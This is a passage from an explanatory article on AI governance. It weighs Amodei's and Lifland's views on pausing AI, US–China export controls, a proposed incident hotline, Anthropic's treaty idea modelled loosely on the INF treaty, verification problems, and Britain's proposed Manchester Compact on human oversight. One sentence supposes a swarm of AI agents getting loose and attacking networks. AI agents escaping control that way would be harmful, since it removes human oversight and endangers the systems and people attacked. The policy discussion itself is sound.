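Amodei and Lifland agree on this but draw opposite conclusions. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He thinks the United States has enough of a lead to be moderately cautious and should protect it by restricting exports of advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and supports the three bills on chips and export controls that Amodei wants Congress to pass.

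Lifland doubts that moderate caution is enough. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has, so China would have to slow down too. He proposes that American developers pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China they are serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, they would resume research and go as slowly as they could without losing.

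Amodei's plan assumes that a year or two of extra research would be enough to make AI safe, and nobody knows whether it would. Lifland's depends on a guess that China would respond to a pause by making a deal rather than using the time to catch up.

Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat if the Americans did, which further weakens the objection. Companies that are behind learn from the leaders' products, and some train their models on the output of stronger ones, so they would have less to copy. A thief could also erase the whole lead in a day by stealing a model's weights, so spending six weeks on better security may protect the American lead more than it shortens it.

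### A hotline, a treaty and a compact

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk. In May 2026 Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had discussed working together on guardrails for AI, including its biological, nuclear and cyber dangers (Salvador, 2026, *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support*). An institute that supports Trump published the article, and its praise goes well beyond what the two leaders had agreed. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

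A hotline between governments could help a great deal if a swarm of AI agents got loose, because the government whose networks they attacked might mistake them for a foreign weapon. But a hotline does not slow any developer down, and it works only if the other side answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

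In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI development. Scientific American noted that the company gave few specifics but pointed to the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the main one in 1987. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each side kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years, until 2001. American officials later said that Russia had been testing a forbidden missile by 2008, but they did not accuse it publicly until 2014. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

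Verification would be harder for AI than for missiles. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre, but an AI developer can sometimes double its output from the same chips by finding a better algorithm. Inspectors would also need to see what the chips were doing, which means looking at some of the most valuable secrets that either country has.

Britain has a more modest plan. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement would reach further than the White House accord. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding.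 When Britain held the first AI safety summit in 2023, the United States and China both signed the declaration. At the third summit, in Paris in 2025, China signed, but the United States and Britain refused.
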